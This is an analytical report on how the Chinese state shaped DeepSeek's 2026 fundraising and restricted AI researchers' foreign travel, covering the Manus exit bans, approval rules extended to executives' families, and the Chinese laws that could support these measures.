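DeepSeek's absence from a symposium on technology policy in February 2025 suggests that it was not especially close to the provincial government. Wang Hao, Zhejiang's Communist Party secretary and most senior official, held the symposium on 13 February. Alibaba's cloud business, the robot maker Unitree, the electric-car company Leapmotor and BrainCo, which makes brain-computer interfaces, all took part. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China found it hard to believe that officials had failed to invite the province's most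 famous start-up, and thought it more likely that DeepSeek had declined. It suggested that the company preferred to keep a low profile, or that it needed computing power, which Zhejiang could do little to provide.

Trivium China infers this from Liang's absence and cites nobody who saw an invitation. Liang met Xi Jinping in Beijing four days later and may have been busy. Even if DeepSeek did turn down the party secretary, officials could still have screened its investors, since many Chinese funds depend on local governments for money and would follow their instructions. But it would be a little surprising for DeepSeek to refuse the province's leader in February and then let his officials manage its visitors in March.

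### The first outside money

In 2026 Liang changed his mind. On 17 April, The Information reported, citing five people, that DeepSeek was in talks to raise outside money for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Five days later The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, were discussing an investment at more than $20 billion. By 6 May the reported valuation had reached $45 billion to $50 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*). The reported lead investor was the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), a state fund that finances chipmakers.

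These reports all described talks, but Lazarus wrote on 19 May that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government. The round did not close until mid-June, and the list of backers had changed by then.

The completed deal raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion, The Information reported on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) repeats that report, so it is not independent confirmation. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, which would leave about 30 billion from everyone else.

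*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the central government's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as outside backers. Zhitong Finance's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026), a Chinese report on DeepSeek's plans to sell shares to the public, adds the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firm IDG Capital. Neither list includes Alibaba or the Big Fund, the two most prominent names in reports from the spring. One or both may have dropped out, or those reports may have overstated their interest.

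Liang gave up very little control. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership, in which they supplied the capital and Liang made the decisions, rather than buy shares in DeepSeek directly. The Information reported that investors had to hold their shares for five years and that Liang would keep absolute control of the company.

The national AI fund alone invested directly, kept its voting rights and was free of the five-year restriction, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. It contributed only 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round. At the 350 billion yuan valuation given by Zhitong Finance, that would buy roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek, far too little to outvote Liang. But a direct shareholder can normally attend shareholders' meetings and see the accounts, and the government may have cared more about that than about the size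 of its stake.

Liu's (2026) account of the negotiations, *DeepSeek Financing Story*, supports this reading. It reports that Guozhi Investment gave up part of its allocation and ended with 980 million yuan, while the venture capital firm Monolith doubled its own from 1.5 billion to 3 billion. The 980 million is so close to 1 billion that Guozhi is probably the vehicle for the national fund. If so, a state investor chose to buy less of DeepSeek than it could have, even though the company was highly sought after.

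Liang had thus accepted the kind of investor he had once been most wary of, and given it better terms than anyone else. DeepSeek raised money largely for commercial reasons. The Information reported that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. The loss of several prominent researchers also contributed, according to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

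### Foreign money and the April instruction

Liu's account of how DeepSeek chose its investors is based mostly on what people in the industry had heard. A "fund whitelist" reportedly listed institutions with enough money and a good reputation, though it is not clear who drew it up. DeepSeek at first wanted at least 5 billion yuan from each investor. It also wanted an all-yuan structure, and did not want investors to pass parts of their stakes on to others. Very few Chinese funds could put even 3 billion yuan into one deal, so the minimum fell to 1.5 billion.

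The conditions were awkward for funds that manage foreigners' money. One prominent investor reportedly lost its place because it had sold shares to backers from the Middle East. Sequoia China, one of the country's best-known venture capital firms, did not take part either, and the most common explanation was concern about its overseas backers. People in the industry had expected Hillhouse, another leading firm, to invest 5 billion yuan, but it also stayed out. Liu heard that the reasons were the timing of Hillhouse's own fundraising and "regulatory concerns", but not which regulator was concerned or why.

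Central government was restricting foreign investment in AI companies at the same time. In late April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and several other agencies told leading AI companies to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. The Next Web names Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance among the companies. Lazarus says the instruction was given quietly and traces it to Meta's purchase of Manus. Moonshot, for example, was raising $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and an American firm that wanted to take part would have had to ask Beijing first.

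Neither account names DeepSeek, although the wording could include other companies. DeepSeek also had reasons of its own to take only yuan. It was planning to list in Shanghai, and The Next Web reports that companies incorporated abroad expected more difficulty getting approval to list in mainland China. The United States had barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, so little American money was available to DeepSeek anyway.

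The April instruction was a stronger control than the one Zhejiang had reportedly used a year earlier, because it covered the investment itself, regardless of whether or how the two sides had met. It was also narrower, because it concerned American capital, while the province was reportedly screening everyone.

### Keeping recruiters away

A related claim, the weakest of those about DeepSeek, is that Zhejiang officials told headhunters not to approach the company's staff. The earliest traceable source is *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026), a summary published by the Tunisian technology site Noqta on 26 May 2026, more than a year after Osawa and Liu's article. Noqta credits Bloomberg, but The Next Web's summary of the same Bloomberg report does not mention headhunters. Noqta mentions the claim in the same sentence as the investor screening, which dates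 from March 2025, so the headhunter story may be just as old. Noqta does not date the warning, say how many sources described it or identify a recruiter who received it.

The idea is plausible. Holding employees' passports does not stop them from changing jobs within China, and officials in Zhejiang had an obvious interest in keeping the province's star company intact. But they had no clear authority over recruiters in other provinces, and a large technology company can contact researchers without a headhunter.

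If officials did issue such a warning, it did not work very well. GMT Eight reports that Luo Fuli, a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, joined the electronics company Xiaomi in late 2025 to lead work on its AI models, some of which have since beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks. In September 2026, Zhitong Finance reported that DeepSeek had recently lost core researchers to competitors including ByteDance and Xiaomi.

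Liang tried to solve the problem himself when he raised money. In mid-May he held a four-hour online meeting with investors, most of whom DeepSeek had already selected. According to Liu, his most important requirement was that they not poach DeepSeek's people or encourage them to start their own companies. He told them a stable team mattered more than money and resources. He was willing to help other companies, including those that build competing models, as long as they did not poach his staff.

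GMT Eight reports the same condition and credits an outlet affiliated with the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr. The two accounts share so many details that they probably come from one source. It is unclear whether the investors agreed to the condition in a contract or only gave their word, and what would happen to an investor that broke it.

The promise mattered most from Tencent, which was building up its own AI team. It had hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist and had reportedly recruited two important developers from ByteDance. But a condition on investors binds only investors, and ByteDance and Xiaomi, the companies that Zhitong Finance names as having hired DeepSeek's researchers, are not among the reported backers. Other companies were also trying to keep or attract staff. Semafor reported that ByteDance was offering special stock options to keep its own AI team,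 and that a Chinese robotics start-up had advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist.

The no-poaching condition makes the headhunter claim slightly less likely, since Liang would have had less need for the condition if officials were already keeping recruiters away. He may still have wanted both protections, particularly if the official one was failing.

### A leak, a pause and a much larger round

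In mid-July, *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was discussing a second funding round. The Information put the amount at 50 billion yuan. Fan and Li gave a lower figure, at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money.

On 25 July, Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had since told some prospective investors who expected to sign agreements in the coming days that they would not be doing so. Their sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration at online reports of what he had told investors during the first round. In a viral transcript attributed to him, which Bloomberg had not verified, he reportedly discussed China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States in AI. There may have been other causes, but none of the sources cited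 mentioned an order from officials.

If the transcript was genuine, DeepSeek's careful choice of investors did not prevent a leak, because at least one person with access to the discussion passed on its contents. The four-hour meeting in May took place online, so a rule about in-person meetings would not have applied to it. The remarks were the kind of information that officials were said to worry about when researchers travelled abroad, but they became public without anyone having to leave China.

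The pause was short. By 25 August, The Information was describing the second round as going "full steam ahead", and two weeks later Zhitong Finance reported that it was almost finished and that the new investment included state money from the city of Hefei. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed the round, raising $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

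Later evidence came from company registration records rather than anonymous sources. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, published on 20 November, used these records to identify the investors in a partnership that held 17.3% of DeepSeek after the second round. Entities affiliated with Tencent and funds backed by CATL contributed the most, about 9.6% each. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and an entity under Citic Securities contributed about 7.7% each. Other investors included China Telecom, which is also state-owned, and private companies such as the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo.

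DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, and the records do not show it. Yicai Global gives a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and cites earlier reports of a final total of about 105.5 billion yuan. These figures are consistent, because 17.3% of 615.5 billion is about 106 billion. On these numbers, China Mobile invested roughly 8 billion yuan, eight times as much as the national AI fund had invested in June.

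### Does the fundraising support the 2025 claim?

Some features of the first round look like the result of official screening. DeepSeek reportedly worked from a list of acceptable funds, firms with foreign backers stayed out, and a state fund received privileges no other investor had. Liu also writes that Liang had not been seeing investors for a long time, and that most of the investors in the round had not met him in person before the May meeting. One would expect this if officials had been restricting access to him since early 2025.

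However, one would expect the same if Liang simply disliked meeting investors, and the Wall Street Journal's report gives good reason to think he did. The reported criteria for the whitelist were money and reputation, which any company would care about. The supposed restrictions may also have had an exception. Zhang Lei, the founder of Hillhouse, reportedly told friends he had been in contact with Liang since 2025 and that they had met at home in Beijing. If that is true, either officials in Zhejiang approved him or the screening did not cover private visits outside the province.

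The provincial government also had no reported role in approving investors in 2026. The officials who restricted American capital worked for central agencies, and the fund with special rights was a national one. Zhejiang is mentioned only as a source of money. State-owned investors from the province were among Monolith's main backers, according to Liu, so they held a small indirect interest in DeepSeek through a partnership that Liang managed. Nobody quoted in the accounts of either round describes an approval from Hangzhou. This suggests that provincial screening did not continue into 2026, but the evidence is weak because most of the investors Liu approached did not want to discuss the deal.

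State money would probably have reached DeepSeek anyway. Lazarus cites figures from the research firm PitchBook that show government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. A company that wanted 50 billion yuan and would not take foreign currency could hardly have avoided these investors.

The 2026 rounds would therefore have looked much the same whether or not Zhejiang had screened investors a year earlier. They show that the state's role had grown by then, first through a small stake with unusual rights and later through much larger investments by state-owned companies. The 2025 claim still depends on two anonymous people. It is believable that provincial officials asked to be told who was coming to see Liang and discouraged some of them, especially since officials in the same province were advising AI executives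 on their travel at the time. There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that the government was already choosing DeepSeek's owners.

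## How far had the travel controls spread by the end of 2026?

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had imposed exit bans on two executives of the AI start-up Manus, a stronger measure than anything reported at DeepSeek. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, were both based in Singapore. The American company Meta had agreed to buy Manus three months earlier.

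### Manus and the two exit bans

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's timeline on the website of the legal publisher Chambers. Manus released the product in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

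On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but most press reports put it at about $2 billion. Xiao said the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made", according to Fortune (2025). Meta said Manus would close its operations in China.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese laws, including those on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Financial Times had three sources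 for this.

The two Manus co-founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta told Reuters that its purchase of the company "complied fully with applicable law". The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, did not immediately respond, and it is unclear which authority issued the bans.

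An exit ban works only on someone who is in China, so unless Xiao and Ji were already there, the summons made the ban possible. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when it may investigate them, so the method was ordinary. But Chinese founders who had moved abroad now had a reason to be wary of accepting an invitation to meet in Beijing.

The NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase on 27 April and told the parties to cancel it, as CGTN (2026) reported. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision.

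Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that date from 2021. Zhou infers that regulators worried about losing skilled people as well as technology and data, and that they regarded Manus as Chinese in substance despite its move. The NDRC has not confirmed any of this. The exit bans fit Zhou's explanation, but they could also have been meant simply to keep the two main witnesses available for questioning.

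Meta and Manus took months to separate. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus said on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some of the user data generated since the day of the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). By early September it was operating under its founding team, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

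It is not publicly known whether the authorities have lifted the exit bans. Officials gave a review as the reason for the bans, but its decision came in April, and by September there was no sale left to prevent. If Xiao and Ji still cannot leave, the bans are now closer to a general restriction on two valuable people.

### From reporting a trip to asking for consent

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The agencies had already told some founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them, according to the full text on ThePrint.

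Bloomberg's sources said that officials were adding people to a list according to their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Under such a system, a junior engineer who knows how to train a large model cheaply might need approval to travel even if a vice-president for sales did not. Staff could not work out their status from a job title or contract and would have to wait to be told. Changing jobs might not lift the restriction, because the judgement concerns the person.

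Some engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign trips, but according to Bloomberg's sources they did not "necessarily" need approval, so a few may have needed it. For the rest, the approval requirement made trips easier for officials to block. When travellers only have to report a trip, an official who objects has to telephone them or their company, or seek an exit ban. If approval is required, officials can stop the trip without giving a reason by leaving the application unanswered until an event such as a conference is over.

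An official who approved a trip may also have to explain that decision if the researcher never comes back, unlike one who only filed the researcher's report of the trip. The caution Dongshu Liu described among mid-level officials in the state sector could easily affect decisions about approval too.

Bloomberg could not establish how many people were on the list, how senior they were or which jobs might be added. It did not identify the agencies, describe a written rule, mention a penalty for leaving without approval or give an example of a trip that officials had refused. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its requests for comment. The story therefore supports the claim that the rule existed at two or more private companies, but not the impression some headlines gave that Chinese AI staff in general could no longer travel.

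Some retellings of Bloomberg's report added to it. According to The Next Web, leading researchers at private companies were being asked to hand their passports over to their employers, but Bloomberg's text mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also dates the start of DeepSeek's controls to 2026, although The Information had reported them in March 2025. The Next Web's article is therefore poor evidence that passport custody had spread to other private AI companies.

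Bloomberg's sources said the new rule was not necessarily linked to the sale of Manus, though the sale would be an obvious explanation. A later Bloomberg story dates the restrictions to the beginning of 2026, around the time the commerce ministry announced its review. Officials may well have had Manus in mind, but by then they had been worrying about leaks for at least a year.

The rule could most affect researchers who had returned from abroad. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian publication Information Age that China had done well at attracting such people in recent years. "But it now seems these might be one way journeys," he said. The restrictions did not surprise him, since American companies were offering some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien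 Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, who had argued earlier in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval rule had been extended to the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, who now needed official permission to go abroad even for a short trip. Agencies had recently begun to explain the wider restrictions to well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies they considered strategically important, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a summary on a Taiwanese news site.

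The evidence for the family rule is narrower than for the wider restrictions. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told "several" specialists to clear their relatives' trips, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Bloomberg did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. It said that neither the specialists nor their relatives were banned from travel altogether. The sources expected officials to add more people to the list over time.

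Including chip executives was also new, since the May story had been about AI. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary, describes controls widening from academics and state-company staff to private specialists in advanced technology, including AI and semiconductors. Chinese AI companies depend increasingly on domestic chips, so officials who consider a model developer strategically important would probably see the people who design its processors the same way.

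吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, describes an official concern that close relatives could take technology out of the country. Preventing leaks does not fully explain the reported rule that family members need approval for short trips, since an AI executive's spouse may know nothing about AI. According to the same article, outsiders speculate that the real purpose is to stop whole families from fleeing.

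The second explanation is more convincing. Under the May rule, a researcher could get approval for a conference in Europe while a spouse and children took a holiday there, and the whole family could then stay. If the relatives also need permission, officials can let the researcher go and keep the family at home. Most people will return to their children, so the rule might make officials more willing to approve work trips. But it would do so by using relatives as a guarantee, and they did not choose to work in a sensitive industry.

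Bloomberg's sources did not specify whether "children" includes adults, or which agency a relative would apply to. If adults are included, a daughter with her own career might need permission for a business trip, and a son at a foreign university might need it to return there after the holidays. In the state sector, restrictions on people in sensitive posts had already sometimes extended to their families, according to 吳.

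Newtalk reports that there was no evidence that the Manus case directly caused the new restrictions. The story came out less than two weeks after Order No. 841, the State Council's new regulation on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. The regulation created a ground for exit bans connected with industrial and technology security, but it was not necessarily the basis for the family rule. Bloomberg's sources described officials telling selected people that they needed approval, which is different from banning someone accused of breaking the rules.

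### October to December 2026

No expansion of the rule appears to have become public by early December. There also seem to have been no reports in those months of officials approving or refusing a named researcher's trip, or of colleagues blaming the restrictions for someone's absence from a conference. 吳's article of 1 October mostly repeats Bloomberg's story.

This silence is hard to interpret. Officials may have been approving most requests, which would leave little to report. People on the list also have good reason not to complain to journalists, particularly if they hope to travel later. Many may not apply at all, like the Zhejiang nurse who had never tried, so a count of refusals would miss them even if the government published one.

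### From advice to exit ban

The table places each measure reported since February 2025 on the scale from travel advice to exit ban.

| When reported | People affected | Who reportedly imposed it | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI founders and leading researchers considering trips to the United States or its allies | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, among other places | Travel advice, with travel reporting for those who went |
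| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek researchers | DeepSeek's executives; any official role is unknown | Travel approval and passport custody |
| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus | State authorities, during the NDRC's review | Exit ban |
| May 2026 | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Government agencies that Bloomberg did not name | Travel approval |
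| September 2026 | Citizens who break certain trade and technology rules and may endanger industrial or technology security | The State Council, through Order No. 841 | A new ground for exit bans |
| September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Government agencies that Bloomberg did not name | Travel approval |

Who had to approve a trip changed more clearly than how strict the controls were. In early 2025 officials advised against travel, and the only binding rule in the reports came from a company's executives. By May 2026 government agencies were making the decision themselves. The approval rule then spread to more people without becoming noticeably harsher for those it already covered. The controls did not become steadily stricter over the whole period, since DeepSeek was reportedly holding passports more than a year before Bloomberg described an official approval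 system, and the exit bans on Xiao and Ji also came before that story.

Order No. 841 could change this. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions sweeping. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that they were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. But Kyodo also found it unclear how officials would enforce them, according to RYT9's Thai summary, *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026).

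How severe the travel approval requirement is depends on whether border officers have the names of the people it covers, as it does for registered university staff. Bloomberg did not report whether the agencies share their list with border officers, and the specialists on the list may not know until they reach passport control.

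## What in Chinese law could support these restrictions?

Most Chinese citizens need only a passport and, for many destinations, a visa to go abroad. China no longer requires them to get an exit visa, as Lili Song explains. Article 3 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, protects citizens' lawful rights to leave and return. An official who wants to keep an AI researcher in the country therefore needs a specific legal ground or has to persuade the researcher to stay.

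### Stopping someone at the border

Article 12 of the law lists six situations in which a citizen may not leave China. Some, such as travelling without valid documents or having a recent conviction for a border offence, clearly don't fit a researcher in good standing. The others could affect employees of an AI company.

The broadest ground is Article 12(5), which covers people who "may endanger national security or interests". A central government department decides when it applies, and the person doesn't have to have broken any rule. Lili Song found no authoritative definition of "endanger", of "national security or interests", or of which departments may decide. The authorities have used it against independent economists and academics as well as dissidents. Nothing in the wording would prevent a ministry from applying it to an engineer who knows how to train a large model cheaply.

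Only a department under the State Council can impose an exit ban under Article 12(5), so the Zhejiang officials who advised AI executives in early 2025 could not have used it on their own. Under Article 65, the department must also notify border officers and lift the ban promptly once the reason for it no longer exists.

A company can sometimes get an exit ban through the courts. Article 12(3) covers people involved in unsettled civil cases, if a court decides they may not leave. If DeepSeek sued an engineer for taking trade secrets, it could ask for a ban when it filed the complaint. Such bans usually last three months at first, and courts can extend them several times. Song notes that some courts have granted them without properly assessing whether they were necessary. If the police treated the case as a crime, Article 12(2) would bar the engineer, as a suspect, from leaving, and the police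 have wide discretion over who counts as a suspect. But both routes require a dispute or an investigation involving a particular person, so they cannot explain a travel rule for a whole group of researchers.

Finally, Article 12(6) allows other laws and State Council regulations to add grounds. Song reports 178 Chinese laws with provisions on exit restrictions, far more than the 15 Safeguard Defenders counted, probably because Song counts regulations and local rules as laws.

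### How a private employee could come to handle state secrets

Under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, anyone in a post that involves state secrets needs approval from the relevant departments before leaving China. Those departments must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 version already contained this rule, so it was not a response to DeepSeek's success.

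The rule depends on a person's post, not on who owns the employer, so an engineer at a private laboratory could be covered. The simplest way would be through government work. If a ministry hired DeepSeek to adapt a model to classified files, Article 42 would require the ministry to sign a confidentiality agreement with the company. For some kinds of work, such as weapons research or building classified information systems, Article 41 would also require DeepSeek to obtain an official secrecy qualification. Under Article 43, the engineers in the posts concerned would have to pass a review, receive training and sign a confidentiality undertaking.

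Officials could also classify DeepSeek's own methods as state secrets. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers secrets "concerning science and technology" if disclosing them may harm national security or interests (Article 13(5)). DeepSeek could not classify its methods without authorisation, because Article 17 gives that power only to certain state bodies and the organisations they authorise.

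Article 17 also contains a duty that resembles what The Information reported. An organisation that thinks it has produced something only a higher authority can classify must protect it first and then ask for a decision. If it has no superior body, it asks the department responsible for its industry or the secrecy administration. A company waiting for such a decision might well restrict its staff's travel because their knowledge "could" turn out to be a state secret. However, the duty applies to state bodies and to organisations that already deal with state secrets, so a laboratory with no classified work would arguably fall outside it.

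A company may also receive state secrets in a customer's data. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* warns that data from ordinary business operations can fall within the law, especially data related to government agencies, state-owned enterprises and sensitive sectors. An engineer could therefore handle state secrets even when working with a model that anyone can download.

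Working on AI does not by itself bring someone under the state secrets law. Under Article 2, access to a state secret is restricted to a limited group for a set time, which hardly fits DeepSeek's published papers and open weights.

BTW Media's *China revises law on state secrets for data security and restrictions* reports that people responsible for confidential information must receive training before going abroad. For a period after they leave the post, Article 46 bars them from travelling or taking a new job in breach of the rules. Article 43 entitles them to compensation or other benefits when secrecy requirements restrict their rights. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that an implementing regulation, in force since September 2024, added detail on how employers manage these people before, during and after such a post.

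None of the reports on DeepSeek mentions an undertaking, a secrecy review or compensation. Bloomberg's sources said in 2026 that officials chose people for their importance to the country, which is a different test from holding a post that involves secrets. The secrecy law could justify requiring some engineers at private companies to get approval, but it does not cover people just because they are married to one of those engineers.

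### Can an employer keep a passport?

Article 15 of the Passport Law allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security bodies and administrative supervisory authorities to seize a passport, but only when they are handling a case that involves the holder and consider it necessary. Employers are not on the list. In 2015 the police in Ili, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered all residents to hand in their passports, and Song agrees with human rights lawyers that the law provided no basis for the order. If the police lacked the power to collect passports in this way, a hedge fund presumably lacks it too.

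Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law also prohibits employers from withholding workers' identity cards or other documents when hiring them, and under Article 84 the labour authorities can order an employer to return them. High-Flyer could argue that its staff handed over their passports voluntarily, or that Article 9 covers only recruitment. The first argument would be weak if refusing meant losing the job.

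Some public servants and employees of state companies need a statement from their employer to apply for a passport, but no comparable rule for DeepSeek's researchers has become public. If High-Flyer collected the researchers' passports, it probably relied on their consent, however reluctant, rather than on a legal power to take them.

DeepSeek has clearer legal means of protecting its trade secrets. Articles 23 and 24 of the Labour Contract Law allow confidentiality agreements and agreements that bar senior or technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave. Neither kind of agreement gives the company control over an employee's holidays.

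Managers may also have felt some pressure from China's 2021 counter-espionage precaution rules. Article 4 makes companies responsible for educating their staff about national security and organising them to prevent espionage. Under Article 7, the departments that oversee each industry help the state security authorities draw up lists of organisations that need special protection. It is not known whether DeepSeek is on such a list. A manager could cite these duties as a reason to collect passports, although a general duty to prevent espionage does not give a company the power to take someone's documents.

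### When does a conversation become a technology export?

Article 2 of China's Export Control Law covers goods, technologies, services and related technical data. It applies to transfers out of China and to Chinese citizens who provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals. An engineer could therefore break the law by explaining a controlled method to a foreign colleague, perhaps even if they met in China.

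The ordinary technology-trade rules are narrower. Article 2 of the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export covers transfers from China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including technical services and the transfer of technical secrets. A joint research project would probably be covered, but a conversation over dinner might not be. Article 5 allows technology to cross the border freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise.

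The main restrictions are in a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies that the commerce and science ministries reissued in December 2023. Export controls also cover technologies with both civilian and military uses. An engineer needs to know whether a particular method is on one of the lists, because "AI" is too broad a description to show whether the controls apply.

Since July 2026, rules on outbound investment have dealt more directly with people who could take technical knowledge abroad. Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026) says these rules, Order No. 837, were signed on 5 May, about a week after the NDRC prohibited the sale of Manus. Article 13, cited by Chen, Duan and Xie, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (2026), prohibits companies from moving export-banned technology abroad by posting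 technical staff there, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. Moving a core team to Singapore could fall under this rule if the team's technology were on the prohibited list.

### Order No. 841, step by step

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841, and the government published it on 31 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of its 19 articles deal with travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that handle travel documents, but Article 4(3) connects technology exports to exit bans. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the text in English and Chinese.

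Article 4(3) allows a ban only if a Chinese citizen has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters. The words "or other regulations" leave some doubt about which rules count.

The breach must also be one that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, but officials do not have to prove that harm has occurred. The text does not define either kind of security, so this condition probably excludes little beyond trivial breaches.

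The Ministry of Commerce or another relevant central department "may" then impose a ban, so a breach does not automatically lead to one. A provincial government cannot use Article 4(3), but Article 4(2) allows it to ban residents who have endangered national security through illegal activities abroad.

The technology ban has no maximum term, as Ning Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. The other bans in Article 4 last between six months and three years. Article 65 of the main law should still apply, so the department would have to lift the ban when the ground for it no longer existed. But because a past breach cannot be undone, a person banned for one would probably have to argue that the technology no longer mattered, perhaps because the company had since published it.

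Under Article 6, the department must tell immigration officers about the ban and give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and of the ways to challenge it. It may withhold this notice if notifying the person could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Officials could easily use that exception in a case about sensitive technology.

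Song and Guan (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, write that the notice must come before the restriction takes effect, but Article 6 does not specify this. Past practice gives little reason to expect advance notice. A 1987 notice already required officials to inform people as early as possible, yet most people learned of their bans only at the border, according to Lili Song. Thousands of travellers found out this way at Shanghai's Pudong airport alone.

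Lawyers disagree about how much the order covers. Song and Guan argue that officials may not restrict a person merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approval. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control organisation, reads Article 4 more broadly. It thinks the article provides a clear basis for exit bans on people who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken export-control or similar rules. It also mentions the reported ban on the chief executive of Manus.

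The text of Article 4 supports the Han Kun lawyers' reading, since every ban in it requires misconduct. CISTEC's description fits Article 12(5) of the main law better. The disagreement may matter less in practice, because officials who cannot establish a breach can still use Article 12(5). Song and Guan acknowledge this when they call it the existing basis for exit restrictions.

The government already had a wider power, but in an official explanation of the narrower one, carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), it said that some people had illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving China. A specific ground also gives the commerce ministry a clear role and serves as a warning to engineers and their employers that a breach of the export rules can lead to someone losing the right to travel. CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology deals as a result (*China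 strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026).

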